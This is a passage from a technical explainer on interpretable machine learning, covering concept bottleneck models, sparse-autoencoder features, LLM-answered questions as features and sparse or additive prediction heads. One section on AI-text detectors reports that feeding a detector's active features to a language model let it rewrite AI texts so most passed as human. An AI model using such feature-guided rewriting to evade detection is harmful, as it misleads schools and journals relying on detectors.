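The mechanistic CBM scored 3 to 7 percentage points below the original network, with the largest gap on the medical task. The best competitor on ImageNet was the label-free CBM, which was about 10 points less accurate than it had been with its usual 25 to 35 concepts per class. Choosing concepts that the network already represents therefore seems to help most when the explanation has to be short.

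The model misclassified one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction. Other concept names were less useful. Several for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting around the mole misled GPT-4.1.

Labelling was the main expense, at about 14 cents per concept, or $370 for the 2,648 concepts on ImageNet. To save money, the team showed images to GPT-4.1 in grids of 25. On the bird photographs, its labels agreed with crowdworkers' labels 69.5% of the time. Showing one image at a time raised this to 74.0%, but would have cost $9,250 for ImageNet. The crowdworkers' labels are noisy, so neither figure precisely measures GPT-4.1's accuracy.

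Limiting each prediction to five concepts also helps keep the concept names meaningful. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and had GPT-4.1 label the images as before. The real concepts gave better accuracy at three to five concepts per prediction, but at ten or more the random phrases did about as well. The original VLG-CBM labels concepts only on images of their assigned classes, so a concept assigned to a single class is almost a label for that class, whatever its name. In the same test, it nearly matched the black box with just one or two random phrases per prediction.

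### AnyBottle

A general-purpose SAE may have thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to a given task. AnyBottle, the method of Stammer and colleagues, uses a black box to decide which ones to keep. The black box, or teacher, is a small two-layer network that predicts the outcome from a frozen network's embeddings. The SAE works on the same frozen network, and the builder can first fine-tune it so that the teacher gives similar outputs when it receives the SAE's reconstruction. The selection then proceeds in rounds:

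1. Using least squares, fit the teacher's outputs Y as a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far, plus a constant. The part left over is the residual, R = Y − CW, where C holds the chosen concepts' values for every training input and W holds the fitted weights.
2. Take the inputs with the largest residuals, 200 of them in the image experiments.
3. In each of these inputs, find the patches or tokens that strongly influenced the teacher but not the current simple model. List the unused concepts that are most active there. Keep up to 30 that are strong and recur across several inputs.
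4. Score each candidate j by ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j is the list of its values over all training inputs. Add the concept with the highest score.
5. Retrain the linear head and repeat.

A concept scores higher when it is active where the current selection fails. Suppose one output has residuals of 3, −1, −1 and −1 on four images. A concept with value 1 on the first image and 0 elsewhere scores 3. One that is equally active on the first two images and 0 elsewhere scores 2/√2, or about 1.4, and one equally active on all four images scores 0.

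Selection stops when no candidate scores high enough, accuracy on held-out data comes close enough to the teacher's, progress stalls, or the number of rounds reaches its limit. The method keeps the set of concepts that had the best held-out accuracy, then trains the final head on the true outcomes with nested dropout. At each training step, it picks a random cutoff and sets every concept chosen after that cutoff to zero, so the head learns to predict both from the first few concepts and from all of them. After training, the model can add concepts in order until its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to recognise a difficult photograph of a polar bear with 95% confidence.

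Naming comes last, when few enough concepts remain to study each one carefully. An automated agent examines the images that most activate a concept, then generates and edits more images to test its guesses. It still makes mistakes, such as naming one concept after a petrol-pump nozzle when several of the images that activated it seem to show chainsaw handles.

The table gives results averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

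| Dataset | Concepts kept | Balanced accuracy minus teacher's (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 10 easy classes | 34 | +0.3 ± 0.6 |
| Dogs-10, breeds | 37 | −1.8 ± 0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Mixed-20, animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 ± 0.4 |
| ISIC-7, skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 ± 0.2 |

Stammer and colleagues describe AnyBottle both as staying close to its black-box teacher and as matching or exceeding it. The first description is fair for all six datasets, but the gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on Flowers-102. AnyBottle ties with the teacher on Imagenette and Machines-15 and is less accurate on dogs and skin lesions. The teacher is a modest model trained on the same frozen embeddings, so these figures don't show how much accuracy AnyBottle loses against the best available black box.

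Skin lesions were again the hardest case. The set of 447 concepts was not compact, and the model needed 135 of them to reach 90% of its final accuracy. Without fine-tuning the SAE, which had been trained on general web images, the gap to the teacher was 12.4 points. A dictionary learned from such images apparently lacks many of the features that distinguish one lesion from another.

AnyBottle also works on text. With a trained teacher, it kept 94 concepts for sorting news articles by topic and reached 90.4% accuracy, 0.2 points below the teacher. For identifying the role of sentences in medical abstracts, it kept 100 concepts and matched the teacher's 76.0%. A poor teacher limits the result. When the teacher was a small language model prompted to classify the medical sentences, AnyBottle reached only 43.8%. That was 16 points better than the teacher, but a linear classifier on all the SAE's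 features reached 70.9%. A teacher that relies on a shortcut causes a similar problem, because the selection will favour concepts that reproduce the shortcut.

### Detecting AI-written text

Schools and journals use AI-text detectors to make decisions that the people affected may want to contest. Dugan and colleagues converted such a detector into a readable one. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 610,000 documents written by people or by 41 language models. They then adapted existing SAEs to its activations, kept only features whose descriptions scored at least 0.7, and fitted a logistic regression with a sparsity penalty on those features.

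Another version used the ordinary Gemma model, which had no training in detection. Its SAEs were fine-tuned on documents from the detection task, but only the logistic regression learned to separate human from AI text. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Detector | Same kind of data as training | New data, COLING test set | New data, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network (black box) | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
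| SAE features of the fine-tuned network | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| SAE features of the ordinary network | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Grammar and style statistics | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

The readable version of the fine-tuned detector was slightly less accurate than the original and had the same difficulty with new data. The version built on the ordinary network did better on new data than the fine-tuned detector. It caught 89% of AI texts in the COLING test set, compared with 53% for the fine-tuned detector, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts. But it replaces the fine-tuned detector, and its features don't explain how that detector works.

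To check the descriptions, the team had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time, then compared the change in the detector's score with the feature's calculated importance. For the filtered detectors, the correlation was about 0.8 on academic peer reviews and 0.41 to 0.62 on general text, so the descriptions were informative but far from exact there.

Reading the features also exposed a possible weakness in the data. Every trained detector was almost perfect on the peer reviews, which made the team suspicious. Two of the strongest features were the word "thorough" and a double colon after a bold section heading, which appeared in more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Someone auditing the detector can remove a formatting feature if they decide it isn't fair evidence against an author. People can also use the features to evade detection.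 When a language model received the active features and rewrote each text up to three times, between 60% and 100% of AI texts passed as human, while a plain request to sound more human worked at most 8.7% of the time.

### Faults in the dictionary

A set of features can mislead even when each description is accurate. One problem is splitting, where what a person would consider one concept is divided among several features. A small SAE might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. The head's weight for the concept is then spread over several terms, and correcting one of them may have little effect.

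Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a specialised feature takes over part of a general one. For example, an SAE's feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion", because a separate "lion" feature already represents the first letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity penalty encourages this whenever one feature occurs only in the presence of another. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activations for "lion" are their sum. Using both features reconstructs the activations perfectly at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum reconstructs them just as well at a penalty of about 1.4λ. In an email filter, a feature for urgent demands could likewise fail to activate on threats to close an account if those threats had their own feature. A reader who saw a zero for urgency would think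 that the extractor had made a mistake.

The features also depend on the random seed used to start training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of SAEs that differ only in this seed. It counts a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single feature in the other SAE. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% were shared. For a smaller language model and a smaller SAE, 42% were shared, and about 35% of features appeared in only one of nine runs. Some unmatched features still had high-scoring descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Older SAEs with the ‖h‖₁ penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

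*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of this instability is less serious than it looks. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Their dictionaries were smaller, and they compared only decoder directions, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, and the descriptions of these features concerned fragments of words more often than those of stable features did. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently.

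Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. People building interpretable models could also filter features by recurrence. However, a feature that matters little for predicting the next word may still matter for a diagnosis, and a recurring feature can be mislabeled.

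More training data helps only partly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction with 5 million was already close to the full-data result. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same features. More data also did not reliably reduce absorption or improve the scores of feature descriptions.

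The dictionary may also lack the concept a user cares about. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this happens often in models that handle both images and text, because SAE training doesn't specify which concepts to learn. Most of the features the SAEs did learn were hard to interpret, of little use for steering the model's output, or both.

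## Obtaining features by asking a language model about each input

If an SAE's dictionary lacks a concept, the builder can ask a language model about it. The builder writes a list of questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", and has the model answer each one for every record. The answers form a table with one row per record and one column per question. Each column is an LLM-labelled feature, and a simple model learns to predict the outcome from these features.

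Nobody has to label training examples or look inside a network, and every feature has a name from the start. The hard parts are choosing the questions and checking whether the answers are right.

### Questions from experts

*CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) tried this on hospital records. A radiologist on the team wrote 105 yes/no questions about chest X-ray reports, and a logistic regression used the answers to predict 12 labels, such as pneumonia or a fracture. For three other tasks, the team asked 12 questions about patients' notes: ten about common diagnoses, one about whether the patient had a chronic illness, and one about whether the condition was life-threatening.

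The team used Flan-T5-XXL to answer the questions. It is an open language model small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the records never had to leave the hospital. Each feature's value was the model's confidence, computed as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Using plain yes/no answers instead lowered AUROC on the X-ray reports from 0.889 to 0.828.

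| Task (AUROC) | Linear model on the answers | Fine-tuned BERT, a neural network | Linear model on 30,000 word features | Flan-T5 predicting directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for X-ray reports | 0.889 | 0.991 | 0.952 | 0.800 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.626 | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.579 |
| Death in hospital | 0.806 | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.816 |
| Types of illness | 0.719 | 0.820 | 0.830 | 0.711 |

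The model built on answers scored 4 to 10 points below BERT. It also scored below the model built on words, but that model has 30,000 weights, too many for a person to read. When the word model was limited to 100 features, it did worse than the model built on answers on all four tasks. The X-ray comparison somewhat disadvantages the model built on answers, because the reports often state the finding outright and an automatic labeller took the outcomes from the same text.

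The two general questions raised AUROC for predicting death in hospital from 0.752 to 0.806. But "Is the condition life-threatening?" is close to the outcome being predicted. McInerney and colleagues warn that a question such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" would predict well but explain little, because someone would still have to work out what in the record led to the answer. They recommend questions whose answers a clinician can verify by reading the record.

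The radiologist also reviewed the weights. Most made clinical sense, but a sign of a collapsed lung counted against atelectasis, a loss of lung volume that a collapsed lung can cause. The team suspects that radiologists who spot something as urgent as a collapsed lung often don't also report the atelectasis. If so, the model had learned a reporting habit, which would have been much harder to notice in BERT.

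Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, wrote their own seven criteria, including rigour, novelty and grammar, for judging the abstracts of scientific articles. Two criteria, discipline and research type, had many categories, so the seven became 62 features. Llama 2, an open language model, assigned each abstract its feature values. The outcomes to predict were expert grades for 2,000 Czech articles and citation rates for 3,000 articles on coronaviruses.

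Balek and colleagues report that their 62 features predict about as well as SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, which represents each abstract as 768 numbers. However, they mostly tested the features with large ensembles of decision trees. The result suggests that the features hold much of the useful information, but a short weighted sum might not use it as well.

They also used the features in readable rules. Under one rule, an article with an average grade is more likely to get the best grade if its novelty changes from low to high and its replicability from "no" to "yes". Since Llama 2 received only the abstract, an author could satisfy this rule by rewriting the abstract without changing the research.

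### Questions from a language model

In a second version of the method, Balek and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of the dataset, the definition of the outcome and 40 sample rows. GPT-4o chose the features and wrote the prompts for extracting them, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini filled in the values. This worked on five datasets, including bank customers' queries and food recalls, without a subject expert having to list the features.

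*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) used many more examples to predict deaths in intensive care. For each of 1,000 admission notes, half of them from patients who died, a language model proposed 20 questions and scored each one's importance. The team grouped questions with the same wording or short name, added up the importance scores in each group, and kept one question from each of the 50 highest-scoring groups. The language model then answered all 50 questions for every patient, writing "N/A" when the note didn't contain the answer.

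With questions and answers from one language model, the best AUROC was 0.860, compared with 0.889 from training on the full notes. With those from another, it was 0.869, compared with 0.882. These figures measure how much information the 50 answers preserve, because the final predictor was a fine-tuned language model that took the answers as text input. A person can inspect all of the predictor's inputs, but not how it combines them. Many of the answers, such as a list of medications, would need further coding before a linear head could use them.

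### Searching for better questions

A list of concepts written in advance may miss something that matters. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces text bottleneck models, which add concepts in rounds. After each round of training, a language model looks at the examples with the largest errors and proposes more concepts. It also assigns every text a category for each concept, and a linear layer makes the prediction from these categories. Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets. K and colleagues object that the repeated rounds are expensive and that the tests used only about 250 examples.

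Another weakness is that the language model sees only a few errors at a time, and the loop cannot revise a concept it has already added. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, designed BC-LLM to avoid both problems. It keeps the number of questions fixed and replaces them one at a time:

1. Drop one question and split the training records into two parts at random.
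2. In the first part, find the key phrases that best predict the outcome once the remaining questions are taken into account. Show these phrases to the language model, which proposes several new questions.
3. Have the language model answer the new questions for every record.
4. Use the second part to decide whether a new question should replace the old one.

With a single candidate, the probability of replacement is

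min{ p(outcomes in part 2 | new questions) / p(outcomes in part 2 | old questions), 1 },

where both probabilities also use what the model learned from the first part. A question that makes the outcomes more probable always gets in. One that makes them half as probable gets in half the time, so the search also explores alternatives. Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the search settles on the questions that predict best, even if the language model's proposals are poor. But the proof takes the answers as given, so it offers no protection against wrong ones.

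They first tested BC-LLM on 37 bird families, using 4 to 10 questions to tell apart the species in each. It was 68.0% accurate, compared with 66.4% for an image network with a retrained last layer and 53.8% for their version of an error-driven loop. Its lead over the loop is large, but its lead over the network is well within the margin of error, and the network had few photographs to learn from.

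A later test used BC-LLM to add four questions about clinical notes to a hospital's existing model for predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.64 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.70). Four clinicians rated the concepts in these questions as more relevant than those from other methods. BC-LLM averages the predictions of many sampled models, each with its own four questions, so someone reading the full predictor has more than four to consider. A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the sampled models, and heart failure with a weakened pumping action in 47%.

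Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, find features by comparing records in pairs. A language model describes how two records differ and which is stronger in each respect. A second call groups these descriptions into shared features. A statistical model then gives each record a score on each feature. If Δ is the first record's score on feature k minus the second's, then

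P(the language model mentions k) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ_k)

P(it favours the first record, given that it mentions k) = σ(Δ + β).

Here σ is the formula that turned the email filter's score into a probability. The term log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the gap, whichever record is stronger. γ_k measures how readily the language model mentions the feature, and β measures the model's bias toward the record that comes first. If one record is stronger by 1 and β is 0.5, the stronger record wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. Estimating β separately keeps this bias out of the scores.

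The team tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 planted properties. The method found all 16 for $3.45. GPT-5.4 read all the letters at once and found 13 for $0.26.

They then used debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. From 300 exchanges, the method found 29 features, such as concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone, and classified 16 of them as reliable. A logistic regression on these 16 picked the more persuasive of two replies 62.1% of the time. An embedding with 3,072 numbers reached 61.6%, and 3,205 hand-made features reached 63.8%. Since each figure has a margin of error of about three points, the 16 features did about as well as either. But choosing between replies by length alone gave the right answer 59.3% of the time, so none of these methods explains much about persuasion.

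### Using an SAE to suggest the questions

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) combine an SAE with a language model in a method called HypotheSAEs. They embed each text in the dataset they want to study and train a small SAE, with roughly a thousand features, on the embeddings. They then fit a linear model with a sparsity penalty to predict the outcome from the SAE features, adjusting the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.

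For each of these, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate the feature strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times. GPT-4o mini then checks 200 texts against each description, and the method keeps the description that best separates strong from weak activations. One description from a study of news headlines is "mentions being surprised or shocked".

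The description then becomes a question, which GPT-4o mini answers for texts not used in the earlier steps. The final predictor uses these answers and no longer needs the SAE, so a poor description lowers its accuracy, as in De Santis and colleagues' mechanistic CBM.

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this cost. Let the outcome lie between 0 and 1, and let S be the difference in its average between texts with and without a property. Then

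S(description) ≥ S(SAE feature) − (1 − m)/q.

Here m is either the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature or the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description, whichever is smaller. The divisor q is the smaller of the share of texts that don't fit the description and the share that don't activate the feature. If m is 0.9, and 10% of texts fit the description and 10% activate the feature, the loss is at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. An SAE feature with a difference of 0.30 would then give a question with a difference of at least 0.19. Nearly all the differences in the headline data were below 0.2, so the guarantee is weak there and the test on new texts matters more.

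The table compares HypotheSAEs with the best result from any of three other methods. Each method produced 20 questions per dataset, and a question counted as significant if it still helped to predict the outcome when used alongside the other 19.

| Outcome | Significant questions | Best other method | Overall score | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two headlines got more clicks | 15 | 5 | AUROC 0.69 | 0.66 |
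| Star rating of a restaurant review | 15 | 12 | R² 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Party of a speaker in the US Congress | 15 | 10 | AUROC 0.70 | 0.68 |

HypotheSAEs found many more useful questions but predicted only slightly better overall. On restaurant reviews, it predicted worse than a method that prompts a language model for hypotheses directly. Some of that method's best predictors, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating. The questions from HypotheSAEs were more specific, covering food poisoning and dishonest business practices, though they also covered enthusiastic exclamation marks.

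A question can predict the outcome on new texts and still mislead. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers, so the phrase probably reflects who was running the proceedings. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends HypotheSAEs to handle such cases. The researcher names a background variable, such as policy area, and the method compares texts within each group by subtracting the group's average from both features and outcomes. It can also give small groups more weight. If a feature is associated with opposite outcomes in different groups, this correction fails, and the researcher needs a separate feature weight for each group.

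Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), who developed HypotheSAEs, argue in *Position* that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In one evaluation with 113 text classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the original activations. In another, with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using an SAE. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, which puts it at a disadvantage when the concept is already known.

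An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it provides thousands of candidates that a statistical test can screen. HypotheSAEs fits this argument, since it uses an SAE to find the question and a language model to answer it for each input. Peng and colleagues acknowledge some newer positive results for SAEs on known concepts, so this distinction between known and unknown concepts may not hold.

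### What wrong answers do to the simple model

The effect of wrong answers depends on whether the errors are related to the outcome. Suppose half of 1,000 patients smoke, and that 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers return to hospital. The language model gets 10% of its answers wrong in each group, at random. The 500 patients it labels as smokers then include 50 non-smokers, and 190 of the 500 (38%) return. Of the 500 it labels as non-smokers, 110 (22%) return, so the difference between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16.

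If a yes/no feature is true of half the inputs and a share e of the answers is wrong at random, the feature's correlation with the outcome falls to 1 − 2e times its true value. With 10% errors, 80% of the correlation remains. The loss is larger for rare features. If only 5% of 1,000 patients smoke, the same error rate produces 45 correct "yes" answers and 95 false ones, and only about half the correlation remains.

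Errors that depend on the outcome are more dangerous. Suppose smoking has no effect, so that half of the 200 patients who return are smokers and so are half of the 800 who don't. The language model's only mistake is to label 20 of the 100 non-smokers who return as smokers, because their notes suggest that they are in poor health and likely to return. Now 120 of the 520 patients labeled as smokers return, or 23%, compared with 80 of the 480 labeled as non-smokers, or 17%. Although 98% of the model's answers are correct, they make smokers appear about six percentage points more likely to return.

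If a language model's mistake causes the feature "smokes" to contain information about a patient's general health, this is leakage. Testing the predictor on new patients wouldn't reveal it, because the language model would make the same mistake and the feature would still be predictive.

### Counting the calls

With 10,000 records and 50 questions, asking each question separately takes 500,000 calls, while asking all 50 at once, as K and colleagues do, takes 10,000. If each record is 1,000 tokens long and each question 20, the language model processes about 510 million tokens the first way and 20 million the second. But asking the questions together lets the answer to one influence the next, so the two methods are worth comparing on a small sample.

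Searching over questions multiplies the number of language model calls. With five questions and five passes, BC-LLM replaces a question 25 times. Each replacement needs one call per record, so 10,000 records require 250,000 calls. HypotheSAEs avoids most of these calls because it computes SAE features without a language model and needs answers only for the final 20 questions. On the congressional speeches it cost $1.29, compared with $11.02 and $69.92 for two methods that use a language model throughout, even though those methods processed fewer speeches.

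A smaller model can also answer the questions in place of the large one. Urrutia, Calderon and Barriere (2023), in *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction*, trained a small BERT-style network on a large model's answers and fed the small network's output into a decision tree. The small network could also answer new yes/no questions, but it may reproduce the large model's mistakes.

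### Checking the answers

The most direct check is to have people answer the same questions for a sample of records. In McInerney and colleagues' study, a radiologist did this for 50 reports, but some of the 105 features never occurred in them, so the team couldn't measure how well Flan-T5 detected those features. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for rare features. In the example where 5% of patients smoke, 90% of the model's answers are right, but only 32% of its "yes" answers are. It therefore helps to sample the "yes" and "no" answers separately.

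The builder should also ask the model the same questions again and count how many answers change. Balek and colleagues made Llama 2's answers repeatable by setting it to always choose the most likely next word. A repeatable answer can still depend on how the question is worded, so the builder should repeat the test with reworded questions.

A builder who switches language models needs to test the new one, because the head's weights were fitted to the old model's answers. Before switching, the builder can label the same sample with both models and refit the head if the answers differ much. Balek and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o mini, which guards against silent updates. Different models can have very different biases. Arnaudo and colleagues had four models compare the same pairs of student essays and found position biases β as large as 2.6 in either direction. With a bias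 of 2.6, a model choosing between two equally good essays picks the one in its preferred position 93% of the time.

Finally, the builder should ask the language model to predict the outcome, to see how well it can. Flan-T5 predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.816, so its answers to other questions about those patients could easily have reflected how ill they seemed. If the model predicts well, the human check should compare its error rates for records with and without the outcome. Among the non-smokers in the smoking example, the model wrongly identified smoking in 20% of those who returned and none of those who didn't.

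Some precautions reduce the risk. K and colleagues used only the parts of each record that doctors had at admission, since later notes may record that the patient died. Feng and colleagues sometimes hid the name of the outcome when asking for new questions. Neither precaution stops a language model from inferring the outcome from the symptoms.

### Answers are not the language model's own reasons

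LLM-labelled features record a language model's judgments about each input, but they don't show how the model would make the prediction itself. In the ChangeMyView test, the language model picked the more persuasive reply only 56.9% of the time when asked directly, worse than choosing by length. The logistic regression did better using scores from the same kind of model because it had learned from real outcomes how much weight to give each feature.

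Asking models for their reasons doesn't close this gap. When Arnaudo and colleagues had four models compare essays, each model also listed the qualities that made the winner better. Predicting these lists from the essays' estimated scores reduced the error by only 3% to 23% compared with assuming that a model mentions each quality at a fixed rate, whatever the essays are like. The stated reasons therefore depended heavily on which qualities each model usually mentions.

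A head built on LLM-labelled features is best treated as a replacement for the language model, and its accuracy should be tested separately. Calling it a surrogate would require evidence that it makes the same predictions as the model. Dugan and colleagues at least took their SAE features from the activations of the text detector they had fine-tuned.

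## Fitting the sparse or additive model, on outcomes or on the black box's outputs

Fitting the head determines how much each extracted feature counts. The result depends mainly on how simple the head must be and on whether it is trained on true outcomes or on a black box's outputs.

### A short weighted sum

For a yes/no outcome, the usual linear head is a logistic regression. Let c_i hold the feature values for input i, and let y_i be +1 if the outcome is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The builder looks for the weights w and intercept b that minimise

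(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·c_i + b))) + λ‖w‖₁.

The first part is the logistic loss, averaged over n inputs. It is small when the score w·c_i + b has the right sign and is far from zero. The email filter gave the payroll contractor's legitimate message a score of 2.0, which gives a loss of 2.13. After the employee's correction, the score was −0.5 and the loss was 0.47.

The second part is the L1 penalty, also known as the lasso, which is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each unit of a weight's size adds λ to the penalty, so a feature gets a weight of exactly zero unless it reduces the loss by more than λ per unit. An L2 penalty uses squared weights instead. It is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks weights but rarely makes one exactly zero.

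The difference is easiest to see in a linear regression with uncorrelated features on the same scale. Suppose the best weights without a penalty are 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1. With λ = 0.2, a standard L1 penalty changes them to 0.7, 0.1 and 0, while an L2 penalty of similar strength gives 0.75, 0.25 and −0.08. Since L1 also shrinks the useful weights, builders often refit the surviving features with little or no penalty. They should also put all features on one scale before fitting, because a feature that runs from 0 to 100 needs only a small weight and would otherwise incur little penalty.

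A builder can also limit the number of features directly. This is much harder to compute, because 30 features already have more than a billion possible subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews solvers that find the best subset for linear regression, in one recent case with up to 100,000 features. It reports that exact solutions can be more accurate and easier to read than the lasso's. Some solvers also restrict the weights to small whole numbers, which produces a scoring system that a nurse could add up by hand.

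### How many features to keep

The builder usually fits a series of heads with decreasing λ and measures each one's loss on held-out data. The loss tends to fall quickly and then level off. The head with the lowest loss often has more features than it needs, so a common rule is to take the sparsest head whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest. If the builder selects features using all the data before holding some back, the measured accuracy will be too high.

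The alternative is to limit the number of features to what a person can check. Movva and colleagues fixed the total at 20, while De Santis and colleagues aimed for an average of five per prediction. A head that uses five features per prediction may still have thousands in total, in which case a person can check one decision quickly but can't read the whole model.

### Why correlated features make weights unstable

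Suppose two features in the email filter, "demands action within a day" and "uses urgent language", almost always have the same value. The data then show how much the pair matters but give little evidence about either feature alone. In a linear regression with two features whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. When ρ is 0.988, the variance is about 42 times as large, so the margin of error is about 6.5 times as wide.

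L1 tends to keep one such feature and drop the other, and a few different training examples can reverse the choice. The elastic net combines both penalties:

λ(α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²/2),

where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of squared weights and α sets the mix. Say two identical features need a total weight of 1. L1 costs the same whether the weights are 1 and 0 or ½ and ½. The squared weights add up to 1 for the uneven split but only ½ for the even one, so the elastic net divides the weight equally. This is more stable, but the list of features is longer, and someone who corrects only one of the two concepts will change the score by only half as much.

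It's often better to merge near-duplicate features before fitting. The builder can also refit the head on many resamplings of the data and count how often each feature is kept, as Goodfire did for its DNA statistics. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that list many sparse models with nearly the same accuracy, or calculate how far a feature's importance can vary among them. A feature with zero weight in one head may have a large weight in another that predicts equally well, so a zero weight doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant.

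### Curves instead of weights

An additive model (GAM), which replaces each weight with a curve, has the form

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p),

where E[y] is the expected outcome and each f is a curve that averages zero over the data. For yes/no outcomes, g converts a probability to log-odds, the scale of the email filter's score. A linear head is the special case in which every f is a straight line. If a feature can only be yes or no, its curve has just two points, so a GAM gains nothing over a linear head unless it also combines features. Curves are useful for counts, measurements and soft concept scores.

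Two common ways to fit the curves are splines and boosted trees. Splines join smooth pieces, with a penalty on wiggles. Boosted trees go through the features in turn, adding a small step function to each curve to reduce the remaining error. Averaging many such fits makes the curves less erratic. Trees capture sudden jumps better than splines, but their curves are more jagged where data are scarce.

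Each curve shows an input's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. On the log-odds scale, a contribution of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds. A contribution of zero is average and does not mean there is no risk. Plotting how many training examples lie under each part of the curve also helps, since a sharp bend based on six patients may be noise.

Separate curves for each feature can't capture some effects. People rent bicycles mostly at 7–9 a.m. and 5–7 p.m. on working days, but around midday at weekends. A single curve for the hour plus a fixed weekend adjustment can't represent both patterns. A pairwise term f(hour, working day) can, and builders can plot it as a heat map or as two curves. A model with p features has p(p − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 190 for 20 features, so builders usually keep only a few.

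Because the parts add up, a person can edit one without retraining the rest. Suppose the email filter's curve for the number of links rises up to 15 and then drops sharply, because the messages with the most links in the training data were the company's own newsletters. A fraudster could then lower a message's score by adding links. The builder can replace the drop with a flat line at the height reached at 15. This will make the filter harsher on newsletters, so it also needs a feature that identifies them. The edit may be incomplete, since other features common in newsletters, such as an unsubscribe button, can also lower the score for the same reason. The builder should inspect related curves and test the edited model again.

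Language models can help with this inspection. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that LLMs can describe GAMs in words, answer questions about them and help debug them.

### Emb-GAM: an additive model for text

The natural readable features of text are words and short phrases, but there are far too many. One set of 2,313 sentences from financial news contains 39,597 different three-word phrases, and 91% of them appear only once, so a model with a separate weight for each phrase would mostly fit noise.

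*Emb-GAM* lets phrases with similar meanings share what they learn. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, describe the method under the later name Aug-GAM. It works as follows:

1. Split each text into words and short phrases.
2. Pass every phrase through a language model separately to get its embedding φ(x_i).
3. Add up the embeddings of all the phrases in the text.
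4. Fit a linear model with an L2 penalty to the total:

g(E[y]) = β + w·Σφ(x_i).

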